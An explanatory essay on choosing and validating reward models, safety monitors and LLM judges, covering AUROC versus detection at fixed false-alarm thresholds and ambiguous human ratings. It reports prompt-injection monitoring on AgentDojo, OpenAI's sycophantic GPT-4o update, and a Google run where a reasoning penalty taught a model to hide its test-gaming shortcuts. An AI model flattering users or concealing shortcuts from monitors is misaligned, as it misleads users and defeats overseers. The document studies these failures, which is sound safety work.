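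The best evidence that reasons matter comes from an attempt to improve them by training Qwen3-14B further as a reward model in two ways. One version was rewarded for every correct verdict, and the other only when its reasons also matched the reference. On HelpSteer3, the first version's accuracy rose from 74.1% to 75.5%, but its rate of wrong reasons also rose, from 40.0% to 46.9%. The second version reached 76.3% accuracy and cut wrong reasons to 29.2%.

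The policy trained with the second version averaged 61.7 on eight tests, compared with 59.4 for the first and 59.1 for the original Qwen3-14B. The first version's extra wrong reasons therefore did no visible harm. A cutoff for rejecting a reward model based on its rate of wrong reasons would be hard to choose, since a rate of 47% was harmless in one run and 59% accompanied a collapse in another.

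### Weighting errors by harm

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss et al., 2026) examines which wrong verdicts damage training. Suppose a reward model gives the policy's answers to a prompt an average score of .6, but scores a better answer .2 and a worse one .3. Ordinary accuracy counts this as an error, but it does little harm because both score below average, so training will usually make both answers rarer. If the scores were .7 and .8, training would push the policy towards the worse answer.

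Harm-aware accuracy does not count an error when every worse answer scores below the policy's average. Calculating that average requires sample answers from the policy, but this takes far less compute than a training run.

Some errors in a reward model can even help training. Suppose the best answer to a prompt has a true quality of 1, a decent answer has 0.8, and all others have −1, and the policy is initially much more likely to write the decent answer than the best one. Shang and colleagues prove that training on the true values can leave the policy stuck on the decent answer for an arbitrarily long time. If the reward model wrongly gives the decent answer −1, the policy moves straight to the best one.

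They saw a similar effect when they trained a small language model to follow two formatting rules at once. When one rule was much easier than the other at the start, giving half credit for each rule could lead the model to learn only the easy one, while giving credit only for following both could teach it both. When the rules were about equally hard, both schemes tended to work.

To test harm-aware accuracy, Shang and colleagues trained four language models with 13 reward models each, again using ArmoRM as the ground truth. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted better than ordinary accuracy which reward model would improve the policy most. They also tried giving less weight to answers the policy rarely writes, but this did not help consistently.

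None of the correlations with true improvement reached .4, and some were negative. With 13 reward models, a rho below about .56 is not significant at the 5% level. Shang and colleagues conclude that predicting success in training may require more than adjustments to accuracy.

For now, a developer who has used a benchmark to remove the bad reward models probably has to test the rest in short training runs with the actual policy. Short runs can also mislead. In the three-answer example, Q is far ahead after one step, and only a longer run would show that Q leads the policy to the wrong answer.

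## Does a good overall score mean a monitor works at its alarm threshold?

Like reward models, monitors are often chosen by a general score and then used in one particular way. AUROC averages over all thresholds, but a monitor in use has only one, so a monitor with an excellent AUROC can miss most bad cases at the false-alarm rate its reviewers can handle.

### How detection curves cross

A monitor's detection curve (most papers call it the ROC curve) plots its detection rate against its false-alarm rate over all thresholds, and AUROC is the area under that curve. A monitor whose curve is higher everywhere is better at any false-alarm rate, but when two curves cross, the better choice depends on how many false alarms the user can accept.

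The curves of monitors A and B in the opening example cross. A detects 40% until the false alarm rate reaches 5%, where its detection rate jumps to 100%. The area under this curve is .05 × .40 + .95 × 1 = .97. B detects 70% from the start and improves slowly, for an area of .92. B's detection rate is therefore higher below 5% false alarms, but A's is higher from there on.

Suppose the company receives a million messages, of which 100 are bad. At 1% false alarms, each monitor raises about 10,000 false alarms, but A catches 40 of the bad messages and B catches 70. Reviewers have almost the same workload with either monitor, but about one in 144 of B's alarms is real, compared with about one in 250 of A's. If bad messages were a hundred times as common, far more of the alarms would be real, but both AUROCs would stay the same.

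AUROC gives little weight to the part of the curve that matters here. The range from 0 to 1% false alarms is only a hundredth of the width of the graph, so a monitor that catches nothing in that range can still have an AUROC of .99. In general, if a monitor's detection rate is d at a false-alarm rate of α, its AUROC can be anywhere from

d(1 − α) to 1 − α(1 − d).

A monitor with a 70% detection rate at a 1% false-alarm rate can have an AUROC anywhere from .693 to .997. Real curves are rarely so extreme, but *Evaluating Anomaly Detectors for Simulated Highly Imbalanced Industrial Classification Problems* (2026) also notes that curves with the same AUROC can behave quite differently, so it considers performance at the target false-alarm rate as well.

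*PSA*, a LessWrong post, asks alignment researchers to report detection rates at false-alarm rates of 0.1%, 1% and 5%. The idea comes from research on privacy attacks. An attack that reveals a secret about one person in 1,000 with certainty, and guesses about everyone else, can have the same AUROC as one that does slightly better than guessing for everybody, though only the first is a serious threat. The post adds that privacy attacks became easier to compare once researchers started reporting detection at low false-alarm rates.

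### Monitors tested at their thresholds

Gao audited this problem in detail on four tasks, including recognising high-stakes requests and predicting whether a language model would refuse a request. For each task, Gao compared a monitor that used only text, one that used the model's internal activity, and one that combined both. Gao set the thresholds using separate harmless cases, strictly enough to be 95% confident that the false alarm rate would stay below 5%.

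| Task | Monitor | AUROC | Detection at the 5% setting | Actual false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes requests | Text | .940 | .378 | 0.3% |
| High-stakes requests | Internal activity | .945 | .500 | 1.0% |
| High-stakes requests | Combined | .957 | .642 | 0.7% |
| Refusals | Text | .899 | .613 | 4.7% |
| Refusals | Internal activity | .934 | .719 | 1.8% |
| Refusals | Combined | .935 | .719 | 2.4% |

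The combined monitors had AUROCs of .957 and .935 but missed 36% and 28% of the bad cases. Even at the 10% setting, they caught 74.2% and 78.2% of bad cases, below the 80% detection rate that Gao required.

Part of the shortfall comes from a cautious threshold. Actual false alarms were well below 5%, so a lower threshold would have caught more. But when Gao removed the safety margin from the refusal monitor that uses internal activity, its detection rate rose only from .719 to .748. That monitor misses refusals mainly because too many of them score no higher than the most suspicious harmless requests.

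The combined monitor had the highest AUROC on both tasks, but AUROC made the choice of monitor look unimportant. For high-stakes requests, the combined monitor's AUROC was only .018 higher than the text monitor's, while its detection rate was .265 higher (95% confidence interval .153 to .427).

Gao retrained the refusal monitor with a focus on the part of the ROC curve below 10% false alarms, which lowered its AUROC but improved detection at the 10% setting. In a version meant for the 5% setting, detection fell from .719 to .574. Training a monitor for its intended false-alarm range is sensible, but this result suggests it doesn't always work.

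On AgentDojo, a set of tests in which a tool's output contains hidden instructions for an AI agent, Gao's monitors predicted whether the agent would obey. One monitor, which averaged the agent's internal activity over the whole request, had an AUROC of .922. At the 5% setting, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed at least once in ten attempts, and at the 10% setting it caught four.

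Gao warns against comparing these figures too directly, because the AUROC compares single attempts while the detection rate covers whole cases. Gao also calls the test too small, since it had 38 bad cases and the plan set in advance required at least 40. Two more cases would probably have made little difference, because the monitor caught none of the 38, which puts the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate at only about 9%. A bigger limitation is that the test covered only one agent model and one kind of attack.

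Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026), in *Confidence Without Cause*, found a rank reversal between two monitors on the same cases. They wanted to predict when a language model's confidence in a physics answer would depend on an irrelevant detail, such as the laboratory's floor area in a question about kinetic energy. They wrote four versions of each problem that differed only in that detail, and used a solver to confirm that the detail could not affect the answer. A problem counted as bad if changing the detail cut the model's probability for the correct answer by a factor of at least 1.65.

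One monitor was a linear probe on the model's internal activity, and the other used only how uncertain the model was about its next token.

| Metric | Probe | Uncertainty monitor | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | .760 | .727 | Probe |
| Bad problems caught at 10% false alarms | 20 of 70 | 25 of 70 | Uncertainty monitor |
| AUPRC (higher is better) | .729 | .755 | Uncertainty monitor |
| Brier score (lower is better) | .204 | .214 | Probe |

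AUPRC is the area under the curve that plots precision (the share of alarms that are real) against the detection rate. The Brier score is the average squared error of the predicted probabilities. Neither monitor is clearly better overall. The 95% interval for the difference in AUROC runs from −.07 to +.14, and 10% of the 65 harmless problems is only six or seven, so a few unusual ones could change the detection rates. Mishra and colleagues also picked the best of 28 layers for the probe, which probably inflates its AUROC.

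Their work shows another way an overall score can mislead. On 15 new problems, a related probe had an AUROC of .820 overall, but only .667 and .688 within the two types of problem. The probe generally scored one type higher than the other, so it could order some pairs correctly just by telling the types apart. Fifteen problems are too few for precise figures, but the same thing can happen whenever a test mixes easy and hard types of case.

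### What counts as one case?

A false-alarm rate also depends on the unit. Reviewers usually have to examine a whole task, while many tests score each step separately. If a monitor wrongly flags 5% of harmless steps and its errors are independent, the chance that it wrongly flags a ten-step task is

1 − .95¹⁰ = .40.

If a monitor has a 5% chance of a false alarm at each step, and these errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a twenty-step task is 64%. To limit false alarms to 5% of ten-step tasks, the per-step rate would have to be about 0.5%.

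Errors within a task are rarely independent, so the true figure could be much lower. If a monitor raises its false alarms on every step of a few unusual tasks, a 5% rate per step is also 5% per task. Two monitors could have identical AUROCs and false-alarm rates on single steps, while one sends reviewers false alarms on eight times as many tasks. Collecting more steps won't reveal this difference unless the researcher also records which task each step belongs to.

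In AgentDojo, the results depended heavily on how many attempts counted as one case. When Gao counted one attempt per case, the text monitor caught 5 of 14 bad cases at the 5% setting. With ten attempts per case, it caught 2 of 38. A threshold for ten attempts has to be above the highest score of any harmless attempt, so it is usually stricter. Gao treats ten attempts as a stress test for systems that retry tasks, and a company whose agent tries only once would need a separate test.

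Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, asked eight language models to find errors in physics solutions. The models judged complete solutions in one condition and one step at a time in another, where a single flagged step was enough to flag the solution. Judging step by step lowered average balanced accuracy (the mean of the detection rate and the share of sound solutions left unflagged) from .637 to .614.

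When the monitors checked solutions step by step, the weakest flagged about 82% of the sound ones. It flagged even more when shown whole solutions, so repeated chances for error don't explain its poor result. Fable 5, the best of the eight, wrongly flagged only about 3% step by step. A monitor that rarely raises false alarms can make many decisions without overwhelming its reviewers. The step-by-step condition also hid the later steps, which may account for some of the drop in accuracy.

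Setting the threshold on whole tasks avoids the problem. In *PrefixGuard*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026) did this for a monitor that estimates, after each step, whether an AI agent's run will soon fail. They took the highest score from each successful run in a calibration set and placed the threshold above about 90% of those scores. The intended false-alarm rate was therefore 10% of successful runs, however many steps they had.

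The PrefixGuard paper compares its monitor with four older methods on four benchmarks, varying how many steps ahead the monitors had to predict. PrefixGuard had the highest average AUPRC in all 24 settings. But when the monitors were set to the same intended false-alarm rate, two of the older methods caught 81% to 100% of failed runs on three of the benchmarks. On one of these, SkillsBench, PrefixGuard caught about 62%.

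Someone might still prefer PrefixGuard because it warns earlier. On average, the older methods gave their first alarm with 3% to 12% of a failed run left, compared with 15% to 39% for PrefixGuard (missed runs count as zero). Someone who wants to stop an agent before it does damage should value the earlier warning. The detection rate is more relevant for deciding which finished runs a person should inspect. So even at the correct threshold, a detection rate can leave out something important for the job, such as how early the alarm comes.

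### How many harmless cases does a threshold need?

A company has to estimate its monitor's false-alarm rate at any threshold from harmless cases. Suppose it scores n independent harmless cases and sets the threshold at the highest score, so that only a higher score raises an alarm. Let t be the score that exactly 5% of all harmless cases exceed. The true false-alarm rate is above 5% only if the threshold is below t, which requires all n cases to score below t. The probability of that is 0.95ⁿ.

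With 58 cases, this probability is 5.1%, and with 59 it is 4.8%. The company therefore needs at least 59 cases to be 95% confident that false alarms will stay within 5%. The general requirement is

n ≥ ln(δ)/ln(1 − α),

where α is the false-alarm limit and δ is the accepted chance of exceeding it. At 95% confidence, a 10% limit needs 29 harmless cases, a 1% limit needs 299, and a 0.1% limit needs 2,995. The cases must be independent in the unit that matters, so ten attempts at one task still count as one.

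Using the minimum number of harmless cases produces a very strict threshold. Gao had 69 harmless cases for the high-stakes task and had to use the highest score as the threshold for the 5% setting. On average, a new harmless case exceeds the highest of 69 scores only about once in 70 times, so the actual false-alarm rates of 1% or less and some loss of detection are unsurprising. For refusals, Gao had 372 harmless cases and could use the twelfth-highest score.

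On the fourth task, ST-WebAgentBench, the monitors predicted when a web agent would fail. The monitor that used internal activity had an AUROC of .874, but 23 independent harmless cases were too few to certify even a 10% limit on false alarms, so Gao's procedure left it switched off. It therefore raised no false alarms, which Gao rightly does not count as a success.

The calculation also requires the calibration cases to resemble those the monitor will later be used on. Gao used 100 harmless AgentDojo cases to choose a threshold at which the main monitor's false-alarm rate should have been below 9%, with 95% confidence. In the test, the monitor wrongly flagged 14 of 75 harmless cases, or 18.7%. If both sets had come from the same distribution, the probability of a result this bad would have been about .002. Adding more calibration cases like the original 100 would not have fixed this problem.

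Huang and colleagues used a less demanding rule, which keeps the false alarm rate within 10% on average over possible calibration sets but doesn't give 95% confidence for any particular one. On τ²-Bench, all 18 versions of their monitor exceeded 10%, with average rates from 10.8% to 13.1%. The versions shared the same calibration and test runs, so this is closer to one unlucky result than to 18. It still shows why someone with a strict limit on false alarms would want the 95% guarantee.

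A threshold can keep the false alarm rate within its limit overall but exceed it on one kind of task. At the 5% setting, Gao's text monitor wrongly flagged 2.7% of harmless AgentDojo cases, but both false alarms came from tasks that used the messaging app Slack, where the rate was 14.3%. Monitors can also rank differently on different kinds of task. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, used eight language models to monitor coding agents. GPT-5.6 Terra came sixth at finding behaviour that the written requirements left open, but first at identifying decisions that users later objected to. The second test had only 100 sessions, so chance may account for some of the difference in rank.

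### What AUROC is good for

AUROC is useful before anyone has chosen a threshold. A developer may not know how many alarms a customer can review, and a company may hire more reviewers later. *Data, Numbers, and Geometry* (2026), a set of tutorials, also points out that comparing whole curves is cumbersome when there are many models, which is why AUROC is the standard summary.

AUROC also allows comparisons between datasets with different shares of bad cases. Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model*, needed to make such comparisons when they trained probes to detect mistakes in language models' tool use, because some models made nearly twice as many mistakes as others. AUPRC would have changed with the number of mistakes even if the probes had been equally good, so they divided it by the share of calls that were wrong. *OOD-RL-Bench* recommends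 AUROC as the main metric for similar reasons, with AUPRC as a secondary check.

Most of the probes that Yeats and colleagues tested had AUROCs above .80. Catching 90% of the mistakes, however, meant wrongly flagging about 34% of correct calls for models with 70 billion parameters, and 50% to 60% for models with about 8 billion. If 100 of 1,000 calls are wrong, a 34% rate means 306 false alarms for 90 mistakes caught. This might be acceptable if an alarm only makes the model check its call again, but probably not if a person has to review each alarm.

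Even so, ranking these probes by AUROC gave much the same order as ranking them by false-alarm rate. Probes on the larger models had higher AUROCs and fewer false alarms. Of two models built on the same base, one had probes with AUROCs of .90 to .95 that wrongly flagged 15% to 35% of correct calls at 90% detection. Probes on the other had AUROCs of .72 to .83 and wrongly flagged 50% to 60%. ROC curves can cross even when the areas under them differ this much, but large gaps in AUROC are a better guide to false-alarm rates than small ones.

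A detection rate without a false-alarm rate is a worse guide than AUROC. In Yeadon and colleagues' experiment, DeepSeek-V4-Flash caught 97% of the flawed solutions when it saw them whole, the highest detection rate of the eight monitors. But it also flagged 92% of the sound ones, and its AUROC was .473, slightly worse than guessing. Fable 5 caught 73% of the flawed solutions with a 4% false-alarm rate, and its AUROC was .901.

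AUROC varies less than the detection rate on small samples because it uses every pair of bad and harmless cases. With 100 of each, there are 10,000 pairs, and an AUROC of .92 has a standard error of about .02 by a standard approximation. A detection rate of .70 has a standard error of about .046, even when the threshold is fixed in advance. If the company has to find the threshold for 1% false alarms from the same 100 harmless messages, one unusual message can change the threshold a lot.

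However, a steadier metric isn't always better at separating two tools, because the tools may also differ less on that metric. A and B differ by .05 in AUROC but by .30 in detection at 1% false alarms. With 100 bad messages and a known threshold, the difference in detection would be much easier to confirm than the difference in AUROC.

The company could therefore use AUROC to remove monitors far behind the rest, then compare the others at 1% false alarms. With 299 harmless messages for calibration, it would have to set each threshold at the highest harmless score, and the true false-alarm rate would average only about 0.3%. With 3,000, it could use the 21st-highest score, and the rate would average about 0.7%. It should then measure detection at those thresholds on fresh messages, because the rates in its original table are for exactly 1% false alarms and a monitor may catch less at a certified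 threshold.

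## What if the human reference ratings are themselves in doubt?

A monitor's detection and false-alarm rates are only as accurate as the labels that show which cases were bad. For judges, people usually supply those labels. Researchers ask several people to rate the same outputs, reduce their ratings to one label per output, and prefer the judge that matches those labels most often. Veto rules, meta-evaluation and task trials all need some reference standard, so doubtful ratings can undermine any of them.

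Some of the doubt is ordinary error, which attention checks and extra raters can reduce. Outputs that two careful people can reasonably rate differently are harder to deal with. For example, whether an insult between friends is toxic depends on how one reads it. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, call this rating indeterminacy. More raters won't remove it, because there is no single right answer.

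### Forced choice and response sets

Most studies of judges use forced choice, where each rater must pick one answer. Guerdan and colleagues propose collecting response sets instead, where each rater marks every answer they consider reasonable. On a yes-or-no question, a rater can then mark yes, no or both.

Forced choice loses information that the company using the judge may need. Suppose 30% of raters call a comment toxic and 70% call it not toxic. The 70% may all think that "toxic" would be an unreasonable answer, or many of them may have found both answers reasonable and given the writer the benefit of the doubt. The ratings look the same either way. If p is the share of raters who choose "toxic", and β is the chance that a rater who chose "not toxic" would also have accepted "toxic", the share who find "toxic" reasonable is

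p + β(1 − p).

This share is 30% when β is 0 and .3 + .3 × .7 = 51% when β is .3. If a company hides any comment that at least half of raters could reasonably call toxic, it should leave this one up when β is 0 and hide it when β is .3.

The usual agreement metrics can't recover the information lost through forced choice. The hit rate is the share of outputs on which the judge matches the raters' most common answer. Cohen's kappa adjusts a similar figure for the agreement expected by chance. Both are calculated from single labels, so if a judge and the raters find the same answers reasonable but pick different ones, both metrics count an error.

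### Two judges change places

An invented example shows how this can reverse a ranking. Raters read 100 comments, 80 clear and 20 ambiguous. On the ambiguous ones, every rater finds both answers reasonable but chooses "not toxic" when forced to pick. Judge J gets 8 of the clear comments wrong and calls all the ambiguous ones not toxic. Judge K gets every clear comment right and calls all the ambiguous ones toxic.

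| How the ambiguous comments count | J | K |
|---|---|---|
| Only the raters' forced choice is correct | 92% | 80% |
| Either reasonable answer is correct | 92% | 100% |
| "Toxic" is correct, because the company hides anything that could reasonably be called toxic | 72% | 100% |
| "Not toxic" is correct, because the company hides only what is clearly toxic | 92% | 80% |

J scores higher than K on single labels, even though J gives 8 unreasonable answers and K gives none. Scoring the ambiguous comments as sets puts K ahead. A company that hides only clearly toxic comments should still prefer J, so the forced-choice ranking happens to be right for that company.

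### Experiments on choosing a judge

An earlier version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), tested this by having five commercial language models judge comments from Civil Comments, a dataset of online comments that people have rated for toxicity. It measured how often each model's judgments led to the same decision as the human ratings about whether to allow or suppress a comment, and repeated the calculation for different values of β.

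Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the best hit rate at every value of β. It was the right choice when β was 0, but from .3 upwards Mistral Small matched the raters' decisions best, despite doing 90% worse than Sonnet on that measure when β was 0. This is probably because Mistral Small often accepted "toxic" as a second answer (its own β was .44), so it would suit raters who do the same but flag too much for others.

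A small increase in β, from 0 to .05, also doubled the estimated share of toxic outputs. By the formula above, that increase changes the decision only for comments that 47% to 50% of raters had called toxic. The doubling therefore seems to depend on an unusually large number of comments just below the cutoff, and may not occur in other datasets.

The final version covers 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models. Judges selected with forced-choice ratings performed up to 31% worse than those selected with response sets. In Guerdan's notes on the paper's code, the standard method ranked the best judge, o3-Mini, only fourth. The 31% loss was not typical, and on some tasks both approaches chose the same judge. In a draft with eight judges, however, one forced-choice metric selected GPT-3.5 Turbo to rate the fluency of summaries. Its estimate of how many summaries were fluent had an error 28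 percentage points larger than that of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose estimate was the most accurate.

The main weakness of these experiments is that nobody asked the human raters for response sets. The researchers had only forced-choice ratings, so they assumed a range of values for β based on how the judges behaved. In the toxicity study, they argued that a β of .3 was plausible because the two judges closest to the human ratings had values of .32 and .44. That is weak support, since the other three judges had values between .04 and .11, and the paper's first finding is that judges and people settle doubts differently. The experiments show that ambiguity can reverse a ranking of judges if people are often unsure, but not how often people are unsure.

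### Agreement across a dataset and the best answer to one prompt

Even when everybody accepts the human ratings, a judge can agree well with them and still perform poorly at best-of-N selection. Best-of-N requires the judge to choose between answers to the same prompt, but researchers often calculate agreement over all prompts and answers together.

Suppose the two answers to an easy prompt have reference scores of .9 and .8, and the two answers to a hard prompt have .3 and .2. A judge gives the first pair .8 and .9 and the second pair .2 and .3. It prefers the worse answer both times, yet its scores correlate with the reference scores at .95, because both sets of scores are much higher for the easy prompt. Pairwise accuracy avoids this problem because it only compares answers to the same prompt.

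Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, measured the difference on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena. Each prompt had four answers from Llama models, two of them from the same model with the same instructions. GPT-5 scored every answer from 0 to 100 for best-of-4 selection, with a random choice between tied answers. Landesberg's main metric is recovery, which is

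(average quality of the judge's choices − average quality of random choices) / (average quality of the best answers − average quality of random choices).

A recovery of 0% is no better than random choice, and 100% means the judge always finds the best answer.

GPT-5's scores correlated at .47 with the reference scores, which many developers would consider acceptable. But its recovery was only 21%, and it chose the best of four answers 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. After Landesberg subtracted each prompt's average from the scores, the correlation fell to .27.

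Differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% in the reference scores. The within-prompt correlation of .27 therefore contributed only about √(.26 × .19) × .27 = .06 to the overall correlation of .47. The rest came from agreement about which prompts had received better answers, which doesn't help anyone choose between answers to the same prompt.

Ties made the choice harder. GPT-5 gave both answers the same score in 66.5% of pairs, while the reference scores tied in 16.1%. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) also found that ties are widespread when judges rate answers one at a time. When its judges rated the same answer ten times, at least one rating in five differed from the judge's most common score.

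Developers can raise the overall correlation without getting a better judge. When Landesberg added a deliberately unhelpful answer to each prompt, the correlation rose from .47 to .82 and recovery rose to 67%, but the judge was no better at choosing between the original four answers. Rescaling five judges' scores without changing the order of the scores raised the correlation by about 23% on average and left recovery almost unchanged.

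Landesberg compared those five judges on a shared sample of 500 prompts.

| Judge | Overall correlation | Correlation within prompts | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | .87 | .70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | .59 | .42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | .56 | .47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | .47 | .27 | 23.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70b | .31 | .23 | 18.6% |

Overall correlation and recovery rank the five judges in the same order. Correlation within prompts ranks one pair differently, placing GPT-4.1-mini above Claude Sonnet 4. A company that chose by overall correlation would have picked the right judge here, but it would be wrong to assume that a judge with a correlation of .47 is good enough to use. Five judges are too few to show how often overall correlation would pick the wrong one.

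The reference scores, which came with the dataset, are also open to question. Landesberg takes them as given but acknowledges that they are proxies for true quality. But recovery was still only 30% on a set of maths problems with objectively correct answers, so doubtful ratings are probably not the whole explanation.

### Remedies and what they cost

The easiest way to fix ambiguous ratings is to improve the question raters are asked. Guerdan and colleagues suggest adding a clearly defined "maybe" or "tie" option, or telling raters how to settle their doubts. This works only if whoever writes the instructions already knows how the company wants to treat ambiguous outputs.

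Response sets postpone that decision. On a yes-or-no question, they may be easier for raters, as Guerdan's notes suggest, because raters who are torn don't have to pick one answer. With five answers, however, there are 31 possible sets, and raters will probably need more time. A company that already has forced-choice ratings can collect both forced-choice and response-set ratings on a small sample. In the experiments, 100 paired ratings were enough to select judges almost as well as full information about β.

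A sample that small still gives only a rough estimate of β. If 70 of the 100 raters' choices were "not toxic" and the true β is .3, the 95% confidence interval runs from about .19 to .41. The draft with eight judges found that the best forced-choice metric did nearly as well as response sets until β reached about .2 to .3, so the company might not be able to tell whether it needed response sets. For companies without response sets, the researchers recommend comparing the judge with the full spread of human ratings instead of the majority label. The formula they recommended for this changed between versions, so the choice seems unsettled.

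For best-of-N, Landesberg recommends measuring recovery directly on answers like those the judge will see, which requires ratings for several answers to every prompt. With reference scores for a tenth of the 5,000 prompts, or about 2,000 answers, the 95% confidence interval for recovery ran from 17% to 29%. That is precise enough to reject a useless judge but not to tell two similar judges apart.

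Results from much smaller tests can be misleading. GPT-4.1-mini's recovery was 44% on the 500-prompt sample, 26% on a set of 100 prompts, and 2% on 24 prompts where all four answers came from one model. GPT-5's recovery was 21% in the main test and 80% on a set of 40 prompts. Differences between the set-ups may explain some of the variation, which is another reason to test a judge under the conditions it will work in.

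Asking the judge to compare two answers directly can reduce ties, but it doesn't always improve recovery. On 7,000 pairs, it cut GPT-5's tie rate from 60% to 4% and raised recovery from 21% to 61%, though 500 of the pairs were very easy. But when Landesberg had judges compare all six possible pairs of four answers, recovery fell from 26% to 12% for GPT-4.1-mini and from 80% to 69% for GPT-5, and each judge used more than twice as many tokens. These tests were small, so direct comparison may still help in other cases, but developers shouldn't assume that it will.

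Another option is to report how the judges rank under several reference standards, such as different values of β or different groups of raters. The calculation takes little work if the ratings already exist. If one judge wins under all of them, the doubt about the ratings doesn't affect the choice. If the winner changes, as with J and K, the company knows it has to decide which standard to use.

Researchers can also insert failures into the test data themselves, so they know where the failures are without asking raters. Apollo Research (2026), an AI safety lab, did this with records of AI coding sessions and asked judge models to score the severity of the failures across 2,904 records. How severe a failure is still depends on the scoring guide. Some models scored more severely than others, which matters if a score above some threshold triggers an alert.

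### Consequences for the four views

Combining metrics gives little protection against faulty human ratings, because the metrics for judges mostly measure agreement with those ratings. An average or a Borda count can be calculated without deciding which metric is right, but averaging the hit rate with Cohen's kappa retains any fault in the forced-choice labels that both use. Combining rankings from separate groups of raters would be more useful.

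A judge should not be vetoed because of how it rates ambiguous comments. Requiring at least 85% agreement with the single labels would exclude judge K, which made no unreasonable choices. On the 80 clear comments, K scores 100% and J scores 90%, so requiring at least 95% on those comments would exclude J instead. The second rule is fairer, but it only tests whether a judge can handle clear cases. A company that expects many ambiguous comments would need another way to choose among the judges that pass.

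Meta-evaluation on clear cases has a similar problem. Clear cases can reveal a bad metric, but they can also make a mediocre judge look good, as Landesberg's unhelpful answers show. People often disagree on the cases that would distinguish two good judges. Human ratings can also measure the wrong thing. For example, people may have rated saliency maps by how well the maps depicted a face.

The view that tools should be judged by their task handles this doubt best, because it requires knowing how the company will use the ratings before deciding how to score them. Someone still has to judge whether the filter should have hidden a particular comment. The company therefore has to choose its policy before the trial, including what share of raters must find "toxic" reasonable before it hides a comment. Guerdan and colleagues treat that cutoff as a policy decision, and it can't be derived from an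 agreement score.

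## Cases where a choice made by metrics failed

Questionable human ratings can affect not only which judge a company picks but also which models it releases. In April 2025, OpenAI trained an update to ChatGPT partly on users' ratings, launched it largely because users seemed to like it, and withdrew it within days.

### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the company's decision about whether to replace one version of GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, with another. Results from its evals and a trial with users supported launching the new version, but some of its expert testers had doubts.

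OpenAI trained the update by reinforcement learning with several reward signals, whose relative weights shape the model's behaviour. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. It also added fresher data and changed how the model handled memory. Each change had looked beneficial on its own.

OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, the tendency to please users at the expense of good advice. Users sometimes give agreeable answers higher ratings, so rewarding high ratings can make a model more sycophantic.

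A small change in weights could make a flattering answer outscore an honest one, as in this example with invented numbers. Suppose a user describes a bad business plan. An honest answer scores .8 on the main signal and .3 on user ratings, while a flattering answer scores .6 and .9. If user ratings have 20% of the weight, the honest answer leads .70 to .66. At 30%, the flattering answer leads .69 to .65. Now suppose OpenAI instead added two signals, each with the same bias as user ratings and 15% of the weight. The honest answer would stay ahead with either signal alone but fall behind with both.

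The AI researcher Nathan Lambert thinks OpenAI probably trained a reward model to predict the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this reward was too easy to exploit. *Sycophancy and the art of the model* (Lambert, 2025) also quotes John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, who suspects that sycophancy arises when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer. ChatGPT users rate the answers to their own prompts.

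Before the launch, OpenAI ran offline evals of maths, coding, chat and personality, and the results generally looked good. The safety evals that could block a launch mostly concerned malicious users. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small group of users and compares its results with the old version's. The users who got the update seemed to like it.

In-house experts also spent time talking to the model. Some said its behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not explicitly report sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for a while but had no eval for it in its launch process.

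The A/B test was weaker evidence than it seemed because its metrics included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data OpenAI had used for the new reward signal. A model trained to get good ratings will probably get them in a test too, even if its advice is no better.

OpenAI launched the update because user signals were positive. Lambert estimates that the company checks hundreds of signals before a release, and thinks that researchers and engineers naturally trust measurements over gut feelings. When many scores are good, it is easy to forget that none of them measures the problem.

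The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and it changed the model's system prompt late that night. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI later called the launch "the wrong call" and promised to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality problems as possible reasons to block a launch. It said it would act on proxy measurements or qualitative signals even when A/B tests look good. It also began adding sycophancy evals to its launch process and planned an early test phase for users who want to give feedback. Testers now have something close to a veto, but OpenAI did not specify how serious a concern has to be, so it is unclear whether "slightly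 off" would be enough.

### Google's penalty on written reasoning

Training can also make a metric look better by teaching a model to avoid whatever the metric counts. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and monitors read it for signs of shortcuts, such as code that passes the tests without solving the problem. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to this reasoning.

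Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has the figures, in a passage that Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes.

| Metric | Change during training | Apparent result |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency of words about shortcuts in the reasoning | fell by 61% | better |
| Features of the solutions associated with shortcuts | rose by 26% | worse |
| Share of shortcuts taken without mention | rose from 11.2% to 36.4% | worse |

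A model that is penalised when a grader notices a shortcut can avoid the penalty by taking fewer shortcuts or by mentioning them less. Suppose a shortcut earns 1 point, an honest attempt earns .5 on average, and the penalty is 1.5. If the grader notices 80% of the shortcuts that the model mentions but only 20% of those it doesn't, a mentioned shortcut earns 1 − .8 × 1.5 = −.2 on average, and an unmentioned one earns 1 − .2 × 1.5 = .7. Training then favours unmentioned shortcuts over both honest attempts and mentioned shortcuts. These numbers are invented, but the same thing will happen whenever hiding a shortcut lowers the chance of a penalty enough.

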